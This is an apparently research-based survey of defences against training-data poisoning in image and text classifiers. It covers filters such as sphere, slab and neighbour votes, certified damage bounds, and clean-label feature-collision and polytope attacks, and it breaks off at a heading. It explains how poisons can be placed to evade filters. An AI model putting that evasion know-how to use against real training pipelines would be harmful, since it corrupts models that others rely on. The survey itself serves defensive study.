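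When a filter uses this score, i is the example's label. A negative distance means that the example lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the classifier predicts another class.

A simpler score, the logit margin, skips the division and is the label's logit minus the highest other logit. It is proportional to the distance if the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, but otherwise the class with the highest other logit can differ from the class with the nearest boundary. Suppose the label's logit is 3 higher than that of class B, with a weight difference of length 1, and 4 higher than that of class C, with a weight difference of length 4. The logit margin is 3 and comes from class B, but the boundary with B is 3 units away and the boundary with C is only 1 unit away.

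The distance formula is exact only where the boundary is flat, which in a deep network is the feature space just before the final layer. In earlier layers, or in the original pixels, the boundary is curved, and no practical method finds the exact distance in general. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) approximates it by still using the difference between the logits, but dividing by the length of the difference between their gradients, which describe how fast each logit changes around the example. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the same approximation in hidden layers and keeps the sign, so the result also shows whether a training example is on the correct side of the boundary.

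This approximation assumes that the logits keep changing at the same rate all the way to the boundary. Suppose the difference between two logits is h³. The boundary is at h = 0, so a point at h = 1 lies 1 unit away. The difference there is 1 and its slope is 3, so the estimated distance is only 1/3. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that such errors are common, with estimates much too low unless the point was within 0.01 of the boundary. DeepFool instead takes repeated steps towards the boundary until the predicted class changes. The total distance it covers is an upper bound on the true distance.

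Pixel distance to the decision boundary would be a poor sign of poisoning. Tiny changes to an image can make an ordinary network misclassify it, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) takes this as evidence that most natural images lie near a boundary. Differences in distance are more useful in networks trained to resist such changes. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked images by logit margin and by estimated pixel distance in networks of this kind, and the two rankings agreed well for most of the networks, with a correlation of up to 0.86. The correlation was much weaker in two networks, and none of the tests involved poisoned training data.

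### When the boundary has already moved

If the defender trains the classifier on the suspect data, the poisons affect where the boundary goes. The 30 poisons at p move the midline from 2 to 2.21, which increases their distance from it from 0.2 to 0.41. A deep network can bend its boundary much further around a few examples, since it also learns the features. The clean-label attacks that Peri and colleagues studied succeed because the boundary moves to put the poisons on the side of their label, and the target image ends up on that side too. When the defender then measures the distance, the poisons may look like well-classified examples.

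Koh and colleagues raise the same problem for a filter that deletes the examples with the highest training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each label. An attacker can choose poisons that have a low loss under the poisoned model, so the filter keeps them. Koh and colleagues compare this filter to a slab defence that learns its direction from the data.

Dey and Islam tested the logit margin on an attack that changes the labels of 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but not the images themselves. In one version, most of the relabelled images were trucks labelled "deer". A network trained on these labels classified 99.7% of test trucks with the trigger as "deer". The same network's logit margin ranked the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.891. When the attack relabelled mostly dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.766. The AUPRC was 0.333 for the trucks and 0.107 for the dogs, compared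 with 0.03 for a random ranking.

So the network's outputs still gave some indication of which labels were wrong, but too little for a good filter. Using the loss instead of the logit margin made hardly any difference. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, the loss filter had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. Centroid margins worked far better on features from a frozen encoder, which suggests that much of the poor performance came from training the network on the wrong labels.

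The defender can instead split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no example influences its own score. But if the attacker has spread similar poisons across all the parts, those in the other parts will still move the classifier's boundary.

Overlap between classes probably also made the dogs harder. Even a network trained on clean labels assigned 6.1% of the test dogs with the trigger to "cat", but only 0.1% of the trucks to "deer". When classes overlap, many honest examples lie near the boundary. Almost no honest examples of class A lie as far to the right as p. If the horizontal standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.5, about 18% would lie that far right, and a filter that deletes every point at least as close to B as p would delete them all. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly found that the centroids of handwritten ones and sevens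 were well separated, while those of positive and negative film reviews were not.

### The neighbour vote

A filter can also do without centroids and boundaries and compare an example's label with those of the examples around it. This is the rule in Deep k-NN, the defence proposed by Peri and colleagues:

1. For each training example, find the k nearest other examples in feature space by Euclidean distance.
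2. Count the labels among them.
3. Delete the example if its own label is not the most common one.

The rule suits classes with several clusters, because an unpoisoned dog point in the cluster at +3 mostly has other dogs around it. It uses the neighbours' labels, whereas Paudice and colleagues used the distances to the neighbours.

Dey and Islam turn the vote into a score, the share of the k neighbours that carry a different label. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter deletes every example for which more than half the neighbours have a different label. This is stricter than the original Deep k-NN rule when there are more than two classes. If an example labelled "dog" has 20 neighbours, made up of 8 dogs, 7 cats and 5 horses, Deep k-NN keeps it because "dog" is the most common label. Its score is 12 out of 20, or 0.6, so the filter with the 0.5 threshold deletes it.

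Suppose A and B each have 100 honest examples with the same spread. On average, about two of p's ten nearest neighbours would belong to B, and almost none of q's would. The score is therefore about 0.2 for p and 0 for q, which ranks p as more suspicious. The vote still keeps p, because p lies on A's side of the midline.

The score is also coarse because it uses so few neighbours. With k = 20, it can take only 21 values. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, 396 images shared the highest possible score, so which ones the filter deleted first depended on their order in the dataset. Dey and Islam also tried a finer version that compares how similar the example is to its neighbours with each label.

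A filter can miss poisons that lie close together, because they count as each other's neighbours. Suppose the attacker puts 30 points labelled A at (3.5, 0), well inside B. With k = 20, each poison's neighbours are all other poisons, so the vote is 20 to 0 for A and the filter keeps all 30. With k = 61, each poison's neighbours are the 29 other poisons and 32 clean examples, nearly all from B, so the vote is about 32 to 29 against the poison.

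Peri and colleagues advise setting k to more than twice the number of poisons, so that other poisons can never form a majority of a poison's neighbours. The defender doesn't know that number, but can choose a large k. If k is too large, however, clean examples can be outvoted too. In a dataset with 50 examples per class, a clean example has at most 49 neighbours with its own label. With k = 100, its neighbours may include all 50 examples of a nearby class, which then outvote it. They recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. If classes differ in size, they copy examples from the smaller ones until all classes are the same size, because a small class may otherwise have too few clean examples to outvote the poisons among them.

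With k in this range, the rule found nearly all the clean-label poisons in the experiments. It depends on the poisons lying among examples with a different label. It also deletes unpoisoned examples in that position, such as an unusual dog whose neighbours in feature space are cats.

### Filters built for Beta Poisoning

Some poisons lie so close to the centre of another class that a simple rule can find them. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack of this kind called Beta Poisoning, which is an indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers. Each poison blends several images from one class and is placed where that class is densest, but it carries the label of another class. With enough of these poisons, no flat boundary can separate the two classes any more.

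*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) tests four filters designed for this attack. Suppose the attacker places blends of handwritten fours among the fours and labels them "six". The simplest filter, the mean distance threshold, computes the average of all examples labelled "four" and deletes every example labelled "six" that lies within a fixed distance of it. The average of the fours is a more reliable reference point than that of the sixes, which the poisons distort because they are labelled "six".

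The clustering filter computes the same distances but needs no fixed threshold. It sorts the examples labelled "six" into groups by their distance from the average of the fours and deletes the group with the smallest distances. Because there is always a nearest group, the filter would delete unpoisoned sixes even if nobody had attacked the data.

The other two filters use each point's neighbours. The proximity filter deletes examples whose average distance to their neighbours is unusually small, because the poisons form a tight group. An ordinary outlier filter would delete isolated points instead. The neighbourhood comparison checks whether the majority label changes between a smaller and a larger set of neighbours, since a poison's nearest neighbours are other poisons and those farther away are clean fours.

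Gulciftci and Gursoy used fours and sixes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and aeroplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 20%. They also ran preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives precision first and recall second.

| Filter | Must know the attacked class | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance threshold | Yes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
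| Clustering | Yes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Proximity | No | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | No | 0.55 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.95 |

The neighbourhood comparison found nearly all the poisoned points but also deleted many clean ones. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute these mistaken deletions to points near the boundary between classes, where the majority label can easily change as the neighbourhood grows.

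The perfect scores depend on information that a defender would not normally have. The mean distance threshold and the clustering filter both assume that the attacked class is known. With two classes, a defender could run them in both directions and accept more false positives, but with ten classes there are 90 possible pairs of attacked class and poison label. The researchers also chose each filter's settings to give the highest accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires knowing which examples are poisons. The best threshold for the mean distance was between 5 and 7 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Smaller thresholds missed poisons, and larger ones deleted honest examples.

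The attack is also unusually easy to detect. In a space with many dimensions, almost no clean example lies close to the centre of its own class, but a blend of several images does. The poisons may therefore lie closer to the average of the fours than the clean fours do. If an attacker instead relabelled real fours as sixes, those images would lie at an ordinary distance from that average and would not form a tight group. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not test attackers who try to evade the filters and leave this to future work. In *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, Kara, Koprucu and Gursoy (2022) found that the attack doesn't work against neural networks.

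## How much harm can poisoned points do while staying inside the threshold?

A threshold divides feature space into a permitted region, where the filter keeps points, and the rest, where it deletes them. With a sphere filter, the permitted region for label A is a ball around the centroid of A. Adding a slab filter leaves only the part of the ball between two parallel planes. An attacker who knows the filter can put every poisoned point inside the permitted region, so that the filter catches none of them. The filter can still help if the region is so small that no point inside it does much damage.

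Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to quantify that damage. They wanted a limit that holds for every possible attack of a given size, because a filter that stops all known attacks may still fail against a new one. Their attacker sees the clean training data, knows the filter and the training algorithm, and wants to raise the overall test error. The attacker can add examples but not change existing ones. A poisoning rate of 30% means 30 poisons for every 100 clean examples.

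### A limit on the damage

The classifier is a support vector machine with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It has a vector of weights θ, and its loss on an example is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ · x).

The hinge loss is 0 for an example well inside the correct side of the decision boundary, 1 for an example on the boundary, and grows as the example moves further onto the wrong side. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss. Without a filter, a single poisoned point can sometimes change the model arbitrarily, because the attacker can make its loss as large as they like.

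With a filter, the defender can pick any weights θ and calculate two numbers. C(θ) is the average loss on the clean examples, and W(θ) is the largest loss that any point in the permitted region can have. If there are n clean examples and εn poisons, the total loss divided by n is at most

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε W(θ),

whichever poisons the attacker chooses. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than this. Its loss on the clean examples alone can't be higher either, because no example has a negative loss. U(θ) is therefore an upper limit on the damage for every choice of θ, and the defender searches for the θ that makes it smallest.

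For example, suppose some weights have an average clean loss of 0.03, and no permitted point has a loss above 0.2. With 30% poison, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the trained model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples. If the permitted region extended far enough across the boundary to contain a point with a loss of 2, the limit would be 0.63, which is too high to be useful.

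Steinhardt and colleagues describe this as a game. The attacker chooses poisoned points that make the lowest achievable total loss as high as possible, and the learner then chooses the weights that achieve that loss. The resulting loss is called the minimax loss. U(θ) is an upper bound on it, and the loss under any actual attack is a lower bound. They proved that the gap between the best upper bound and the attack their method constructs shrinks to zero for large datasets if the loss is convex. When a loss is convex, any minimum that training finds is the lowest possible.

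Getting from the minimax loss to the error on test data takes three more steps:

- The limit applies to the clean training data, and the researchers assume that the loss on test data is about the same. This is reasonable if the training set is large and the training algorithm penalizes large weights. It is less certain if there are more features than examples, since an attacker might then exploit overfitting.
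- The limit counts the loss on the poisons as well as the loss on the clean data. This is always safe, but it exaggerates the damage if the model doesn't fit the poisons. In the experiments on images, the model fitted them almost perfectly except at low poisoning rates, so the exaggeration was small.
- The calculation assumes that the learner trains on all the clean examples, although the filter deletes some of them. The researchers expect this to matter little unless the filter deletes important clean examples. However, they set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so even one of the two filters would delete 30% of it.

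The argument also relies on training finding the best weights, so it covers only convex losses. If the loss has several local minima, an attacker could try to make training settle in a bad one. The model's total loss could then be higher than U(θ), even though better weights exist.

### When the defender knows the true centres

Steinhardt and colleagues used the sphere and slab filters together and first gave the defender the true class centroids, which no real defender would have. If attackers can do a lot of damage even then, a realistic filter is unlikely to be safe.

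Two image datasets resisted poisoning well. MNIST 1-versus-7 has 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, each with 784 pixels. Dogfish contains the dog-and-fish photographs from earlier, each represented by 2,048 network features. With up to 30% poison, no attack the researchers tried raised the test error above 4%. The certified limits, which also cover untried attacks, were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, subject to the approximations above.

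Poisoning did much more harm on IMDB film reviews, where the classifier had to tell positive reviews from negative ones by the words they contain. Adding 750 poisoned reviews to the original 25,000, or 3%, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The poisoned reviews had to pass the filter and consist of whole-number word counts, but they didn't have to be readable text.

Irrelevant features are part of the explanation. Suppose two classes follow standard normal distributions with centres 4 units apart. With two features, a sphere around the centre of class A that keeps 70% of its points has a radius of 1.55, so it stops short of the midline between the classes, which is 2 units away. With 512 features and the centres still 4 units apart, the radius has to be about 23 to keep the same share, so the sphere extends far beyond the centre of class B.

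A slab filter can correct for this only if the class centres are far enough apart. With the centres 4 units apart, a slab that keeps 70% of A extends about 1 unit from A's centre towards B and stops before the midline. If the centres were only 1 unit apart, the same slab would reach the centre of B. The film reviews have poorly separated class centres and 89,527 features, one for each distinct word. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that the many irrelevant words enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart.

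The number of features can't be the whole explanation, since Dogfish has more features than the digits and still resisted every attack. The certificate is also less informative for text. For the film reviews and for Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or ordinary mail, the upper limit was far above the damage the researchers achieved, and the true worst case could lie anywhere in between.

### When poisons move the centres

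Estimating the centroids from the poisoned data instead made a large difference at high poisoning rates. The table gives the test error with 30% poison.

| | MNIST 1-versus-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1% | 1% |
| True centroids, worst attack tried | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| True centroids, certified limit | 7% | 10% |
| Centroids estimated from poisoned data, attack | 40% | 22% |

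With two classes of similar size, random guessing gives about 50% error, so the digit classifier is nearly useless at 40% error.

The attack worked by turning the slab. Suppose each class in the two-feature example has 100 honest points, with the true centres of A and B at (0, 0) and (4, 0). A poisoning rate of 30% allows 60 poisons, which make up 37.5% of class A if they all carry that label. Placed at (5.33, 5.33), they pull the computed centre of A to (2, 2). The line between the computed centres then runs from (2, 2) to (4, 0), at a right angle to the direction from A's computed centre to the poisons. The poisons' slab score is therefore 0, whereas it would be 21.3 with the true centres. The sphere filter doesn't help much, because the poisons are only 4.7 units from the computed centre, compared with 7.5 from the true one.

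With a poisoning rate of 3%, the attacker has only 6 poisons. At the same position, they would move the centre of A to (0.3, 0.3) and still have a slab score of 17.1. The effect therefore depends heavily on the number of poisons, as Steinhardt and colleagues also found in their data. They could still certify both image datasets for poisoning rates of up to 5%. For the digits, the highest training loss in that range was 0.12, which limits the error to about 12%.

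This certificate is weaker than the one for known centres. The permitted region depends on where all the poisoned points are, so the proof that the upper limit and the best attack match no longer applies. The researchers also had to search for the worst combination of poisoned points partly by random sampling, which could miss it. They report that the limits were often good in practice.

A failed attack is poor evidence of safety in this setting. Koh and colleagues later tried a more general attack on the same digits at the same 30% rate, and it raised the error by only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 39 for the specialized attack.

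### Five filters and 3% of poison

Attackers may rarely control 30% of the data, so Koh and colleagues limited the attacker to 3% and tested a wider range of filters. Besides the sphere and slab, they used filters based on training loss and on distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The last filter relies on clean data lying close to a space with fewer dimensions, and deletes points far from that space. Each filter deleted 5% of each class.

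The researchers designed the poisons to pass all five filters, then ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it worked against every one. Their strongest attack raised the error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, using about 124 poisoned emails among 4,137 clean ones. On the film reviews, the error reached 29%.

Older attacks, which ignored the filters, failed against them. A defender who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters work.

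On Enron, the sphere filter was essential because it limits how far a poisoned point can be from the class centre. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error by a few percentage points. The nearest-neighbour filter and the filter for points outside the smaller space contributed nothing.

The image datasets again did better. The attack barely changed the error on MNIST 1-versus-7 but raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%, which is more than Steinhardt and colleagues saw with ten times as much poison and known centres. The thresholds probably account for much of the difference, as the earlier filters were stricter and were used together. A filter that deletes only 5% of each class keeps more clean examples but also gives the attacker a larger region in which to place poison. With all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% even with the sphere filter in place.

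### Why coordinated poisons look normal

Many outlier detectors look for points that differ from the rest of the data. This works for random mistakes, which rarely resemble each other, but a single attacker chooses all the poisons and can make them similar.

The tight groups described earlier take advantage of this to get past filters that look at neighbours. They can also get past a filter that learns a smaller space from the data, because a large enough group adds its own direction to that space and its members no longer stand out. A loss filter has a similar weakness. Fitting a hundred copies of an odd example reduces the model's total loss much more than fitting just one, and once the model fits the copies, their individual losses are low.

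Centroid filters are harder to mislead in this way, since 3% of the data can't move a centroid far if the clean examples are close together. The attacker therefore has to keep the poisons within the filter's distance limit.

Koh and colleagues proved that packing the poisons together need not make them less effective. If a set of poisons inside the permitted region produces certain weights in the trained model, then another set, no larger, produces exactly the same weights with only two distinct points, one for each class.

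Under the hinge loss, if poisons share a label and each has a loss above zero, their total loss for given weights depends only on their number and average position. The attacker can therefore move them all to that average without changing their effect on the weights. The average must also pass the filter. It always will if the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Balls and slabs are both convex.

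The theorem covers support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, and some similar linear models. It allows fractional copies of a point, which real data can only approximate. It also assumes that the permitted region stays fixed, but in practice the region changes when the poisoned points move. The researchers argue that this change will usually favour the attacker. The number of distinct points needed grows with the number of classes, and a support vector machine with ten classes may need 90. Deleting exact duplicates is no defence, because nearly identical points have almost the same effect.

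### Changing the training instead of the filter

Koh and colleagues found that penalizing large weights more heavily, which a defender might do to limit each example's influence, generally made poisoning more harmful when the sphere filter was in use. A strongly penalized model is less able to fit both the poisons and the clean examples, so it loses more accuracy on the clean ones when it fits the poisons. The researchers also take this result as a sign that the attacks don't depend on overfitting.

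The attacker in these experiments also knew the training procedure. To see how much this mattered, the researchers kept the attack the same but replaced the hinge loss with a logistic loss, or trained with a single pass over the data. The Enron attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which now reduced the damage considerably. Keeping the model secret therefore helps a filter that depends on the model, but does little for filters that use only the positions of the points.

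Much of the damage comes from the loss function. If training could directly minimize the number of misclassified examples, each poisoned point would count as at most one mistake. An attacker who controls a share ε of the data could then add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the clean training data, or about 3.1 percentage points for 3% poison. The increase on Enron was 21 points. A convex loss gives a badly misclassified poisoned point much more weight than one mistake, so the convexity that makes the certificate possible also makes the learner easier to attack. Minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, and Koh and colleagues suggest trying losses with an upper limit. These are not convex, so an attacker might then be able to make training get stuck at a bad solution.

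Better outlier detection alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfect model of the clean data can't prevent an attacker from adding plausible points that together distort the data's averages. For example, a filter should not remove a man from a height survey for being 1.9 metres tall, but adding enough such men would raise the average height.

### Data that arrive one example at a time

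So far, the learner has had all the data at once. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a classifier that updates its weights after each new example, as a malware detector might. The defender sets up the filter with clean data that the attacker can't alter, so the poisoned points can't move the centroids.

The classifier uses logistic regression without a constant term. Each update adds a multiple of the example's feature vector to the weights, or subtracts it if the label is negative, so the permitted region determines the directions in which an attacker can push the model. If the region for either class includes the origin and the area around it, it contains short vectors in every direction, and the attacker can push the model towards any target. This happens with the sphere filter when its radius exceeds the distance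 from the class centroid to the origin. Wang and colleagues proved that the number of poisons needed then grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, so each tenfold increase in precision requires about the same number of additional poisons.

If the region inside the threshold is small enough, every point in it pushes the model away from the attacker's target, so the attacker cannot reach that target with any number of poisoned points. In tests on four datasets, the slab filter gave this protection over the widest range of thresholds, sometimes even when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

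However, strict thresholds also discard clean examples that the model would otherwise learn from as they arrive. When poisons made up 10% of the stream, the error was usually lowest with thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning too much, while looser ones let the attacker move the model quickly.

Two artificial cases show that the harm depends heavily on the learning task. In both, the filter only limits the length of the feature vector to 1, and the attacker adds one poison for every ten clean examples. In the first case, there is one feature, which is always 1 or −1 and gives the correct label. Every clean example contains all the information the model needs, so the model quickly recovers from a poison and misclassifies at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second case, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information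 about only one of them, but a single poison can affect many at once. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples.

Real data followed the same pattern. The error was lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on the film reviews. When the filters were weak, poisoning the film reviews caused more additional mistakes than there were poisoned points.

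### Searching for the poisons directly

A defender could also drop the fixed distance rule and search for the examples whose removal gives the best classifier. For a support vector machine, this means deleting a given number of points so that the gap between the classes is as wide as possible. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) proved in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* that this problem is NP-complete even in a simplified version with one class. No known algorithm solves every case of it in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

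They also showed that, unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, no general method can get as close to the best solution as the defender wants with a running time that grows only moderately with the required precision. This result covers the hardest cases, so rougher approximations and methods that work well on ordinary data are still possible.

Ding and colleagues therefore turned to DBSCAN, a clustering method that separates dense regions from sparse ones. It calls a point a core point if more than a chosen number of points lie within distance r of it, and joins nearby core points into clusters. The defender runs it on each class and keeps only the largest cluster. Unlike a sphere, this cluster can have any shape, so the filter can follow a class that is long or curved. If a small group of poisons forms its own cluster, the filter removes it because it isn't the largest.

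The researchers proved that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data if the clean examples come from one connected region with a smooth edge and fill it densely enough. Every poison must also lie more than a distance δ outside that region. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who places poisons among the clean examples or just outside the region.

How much clean data this takes depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary, and not on the number of features. A flat sheet in a space with 100 features has an intrinsic dimension of 2. If the clean region is ten times as wide as δ, covering it takes on the order of 100 points if it is two-dimensional and 10 billion if it is ten-dimensional. The theorem requires at least that many examples.

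In the published version, Ding and colleagues use this to refine the earlier explanation based on irrelevant features. They argue that a high intrinsic dimension helps an attacker hide poisoned points more than a large number of features does. This could explain why the dog and fish photographs, with 2,048 features, were harder to attack than the emails, if those features vary together in only a few ways. That is a guess, because none of the studies above measured the intrinsic dimension of these datasets.

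Experiments on artificial data in the 2020 preprint support the general idea. Ding and colleagues generated two classes on curved surfaces and attacked them with one of the methods of Koh and colleagues. Most defences became much less accurate as the surfaces became more complex, but adding features reduced their accuracy much less. DBSCAN identified poisons better than the sphere and slab filters, and its accuracy fell less as the poisoning rate rose. The researchers used surface complexity only as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension. They also adjusted DBSCAN to delete exactly as many points as there were poisons, a number a defender would normally have to guess.

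### What carries over to deep networks

The certificate applies most directly when the defender freezes a neural network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, as in the Dogfish experiments. The calculation lets the attacker choose any feature vector in the permitted region, even though some of these vectors may not correspond to any photograph, so the limit should be conservative for this kind of training. However, the calculation requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to choose a filter on a known dataset but not to certify a dataset that may already contain poisons.

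When the defender trains the whole network, the loss is no longer convex and the limit doesn't hold. The poisons can also change the encoder, so the permitted region may move during training. The attacks aren't necessarily stronger in this setting. Koh and colleagues point out that an attack on a neural network may work with one set of random starting weights and fail with another, and they leave open whether their own attacks would still work.

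Some of the filters' weaknesses don't depend on the classifier being linear. Poisons shift an average of feature vectors in the same way whatever network produced the vectors, and tightly grouped poisons are near neighbours of each other in any feature space. The theorems about linear models don't cover what a deep network learns from those poisons.

Even where the certificate holds, it limits only the average error. A 10% limit on the 600 Dogfish test images allows 60 mistakes, on any of the images. A targeted attack, like the clean-label attack on these same photographs, needs only one of those mistakes.

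## Do the filters catch correctly labelled poisons placed near a target image?

The clean-label attack on the dog-and-fish classifier needed only one poison to change the classifier's answer on one chosen photograph. The poison looked like a dog but was close to the fish in feature space, and a position-based filter could detect that mismatch. Later attacks keep the mismatch but spread it over several poisons.

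### One poison beside the target

Shafahi and colleagues call the match between the poison's features and the target's a feature collision. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, so developers often freeze a pretrained encoder and train only a new last layer. The attack exploits this shortcut, because a frozen encoder gives the poison the same feature vector throughout training. That vector lies beside the target fish's but is labelled "dog", so the last layer can fit it only by turning the decision boundary. In the experiment the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, and the target fish fell on the dog side along with the poison.

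If the developer trains all the layers, the network can fit the poison by changing its features rather than moving the boundary. When Shafahi and colleagues used a single poisoned frog image to try to make a small network classify an aeroplane as a frog, the earlier layers changed until the poison's features were back among the other frogs. The boundary hardly moved, and the aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes. To succeed in this setting, they needed dozens of varied poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, which pulled the target's features into the poisons' class. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), describes feature collision as mainly an attack on reused encoders.

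The defender also has to use features from before the network was trained on the poisons, because after retraining the single poisoned frog's features would have looked like any other frog's.

### Several poisons around the target

Two encoders can place the same images differently, so a poison that lies beside the target in the attacker's encoder may lie elsewhere in the developer's. Even a small gap can make the attack fail. In the two-feature example, suppose the target, from class B, lies at (3.5, 0) and a poison labelled A lies at (3.2, 0). A vertical boundary at 3.35 classifies both correctly.

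The convex polytope attack, from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target instead. If f(t) is the target's feature vector and p₁ to pₘ are the poisons, the attack looks for poisons such that

f(t) = c₁ f(p₁) + c₂ f(p₂) + … + cₘ f(pₘ),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The target then lies inside the shape whose corners are the poisons. Zhu and colleagues proved that this is exactly the condition under which every linear classifier that fits all the poisons must also give the target their label. For example, put two poisons labelled A at (3.5, 2) and (3.5, −2). Each is 2 units from the target, much farther than the single poison above, but the target lies halfway between them. No straight boundary can have both poisons on one side and the target on the other.

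In the test, a developer reused a CIFAR-10 encoder and trained a last layer on 500 images, 50 per class. The attacker changed five of the ship images so that the classifier would label one frog image a ship. The attacker didn't have the developer's encoder, so they prepared the poisons on 18 substitute networks. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each of the eight networks tested, while the polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more against most of them.

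In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that nothing in this attack pushes the target further in once it is just inside the polytope. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slightly different encoder can put it outside. Their version sets all the weights to 1/m, so the average of the poisons has to match the target. That raised the success rate from 37% to 43% with five poisons and from 51% to 58% with ten. It also removes the slowest part of the calculation, so ten poisons took 7 minutes to prepare instead of 603. This matters for the filters because an attacker can prepare large groups of poisons much faster.

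All three attacks still depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an independent benchmark in which the attacker had only one encoder. When the developer used that same encoder, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33% for the convex polytope and 22% for feature collision. Against other encoders, none of the three succeeded more than 10% of the time.

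### What the geometry gives away

The proof by Zhu and colleagues relies on convexity, which also helps the defender. Sphere filters, slab filters and a rule that keeps an example only if its own class centroid is the nearest one all keep the points inside a convex region. If all the poisons lay inside such a region, the target would too, because it is a weighted average of them. So a filter that would delete the target under the poisons' label must delete at least one poison. The surviving poisons then no longer surround the target, because they are all inside the region and it is outside.

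Suppose the filter in the example keeps points labelled A only if they lie within 3 units of A's centre. The target is 3.5 units away, so the filter would reject it if it were labelled A. The two poisons are each 4.03 units away, so the filter deletes both.

The argument can fail in three ways. The surviving poisons may still tilt the boundary far enough that the model misclassifies the target. The argument also requires the target to lie inside the polytope in the defender's own feature space, which the attacks achieve only approximately. Finally, the filter might accept the target itself, since a sphere in a space with many features can reach well past the centre of another class.

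A neighbour vote doesn't have a convex region, but the frogs around a poison labelled "ship" can still outvote its label.

### The tests by Peri and colleagues

Peri and colleagues tested both kinds of filter against the feature collision and convex polytope attacks. The feature collision test, described earlier, used 16 sets of 50 poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training data. For the polytope attack, they made 102 sets of five poisons and used the 500-image setting of Zhu and colleagues. In both tests, the network that supplied the features had not yet trained on the poisons, and they counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. They also tested a one-class support vector machine, which learns the outline of each class and deletes the points outside it.

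| Filter | Collision: poisons deleted | Collision: clean images deleted | Collision: attacks stopped | Polytope: poisons deleted | Polytope: clean images deleted | Polytope: attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Centroid distance | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
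| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

Centroid distance seems to work much better against the polytope attack, which surprised Peri and colleagues. But the two tests also differed in class size and removal budget. The first had 5,000 images per class and a budget of 1%, or 50 images per class. The second had 50 images per class, and the figures match a budget of 10%, or five per class. In both tests, then, the filter could remove exactly as many images from the attacked class as there were poisons, so to catch them all it had to rank every poison above every clean image in the class.

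That is much harder in a large class. If the distances of clean images followed a normal distribution, the farthest of 45 would typically lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the farthest of 5,000 about 3.7. The encoder in the first test was also less accurate, classifying about 75% of test images correctly against about 94% in the second, so the first encoder's classes were probably less tightly clustered. The results therefore don't show that polytope poisons are easier to find by distance than collision poisons.

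Finding half the collision poisons was also much better than chance. In the attacked class, about 25 of the 50 deleted images were poisons, whereas a random choice of 50 would have included 0.5 on average.

The random filter, which serves as a baseline, deleted only 9% of the polytope poisons, yet a third of the attacks failed. Losing one of five poisons can break an attack, and some attacks may succeed so narrowly that any change to the training set stops them. An attack that fails after filtering therefore doesn't always show that the filter detected the poisons.

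Peri and colleagues also tested an encoder trained to resist small changes to the pixels, without a filter. It stopped 98.6% of the polytope attacks, presumably because small changes no longer move an image far in feature space. However, its test accuracy was only 85.2%, compared with 93.9% for the neighbour vote.

### How many neighbours should vote?

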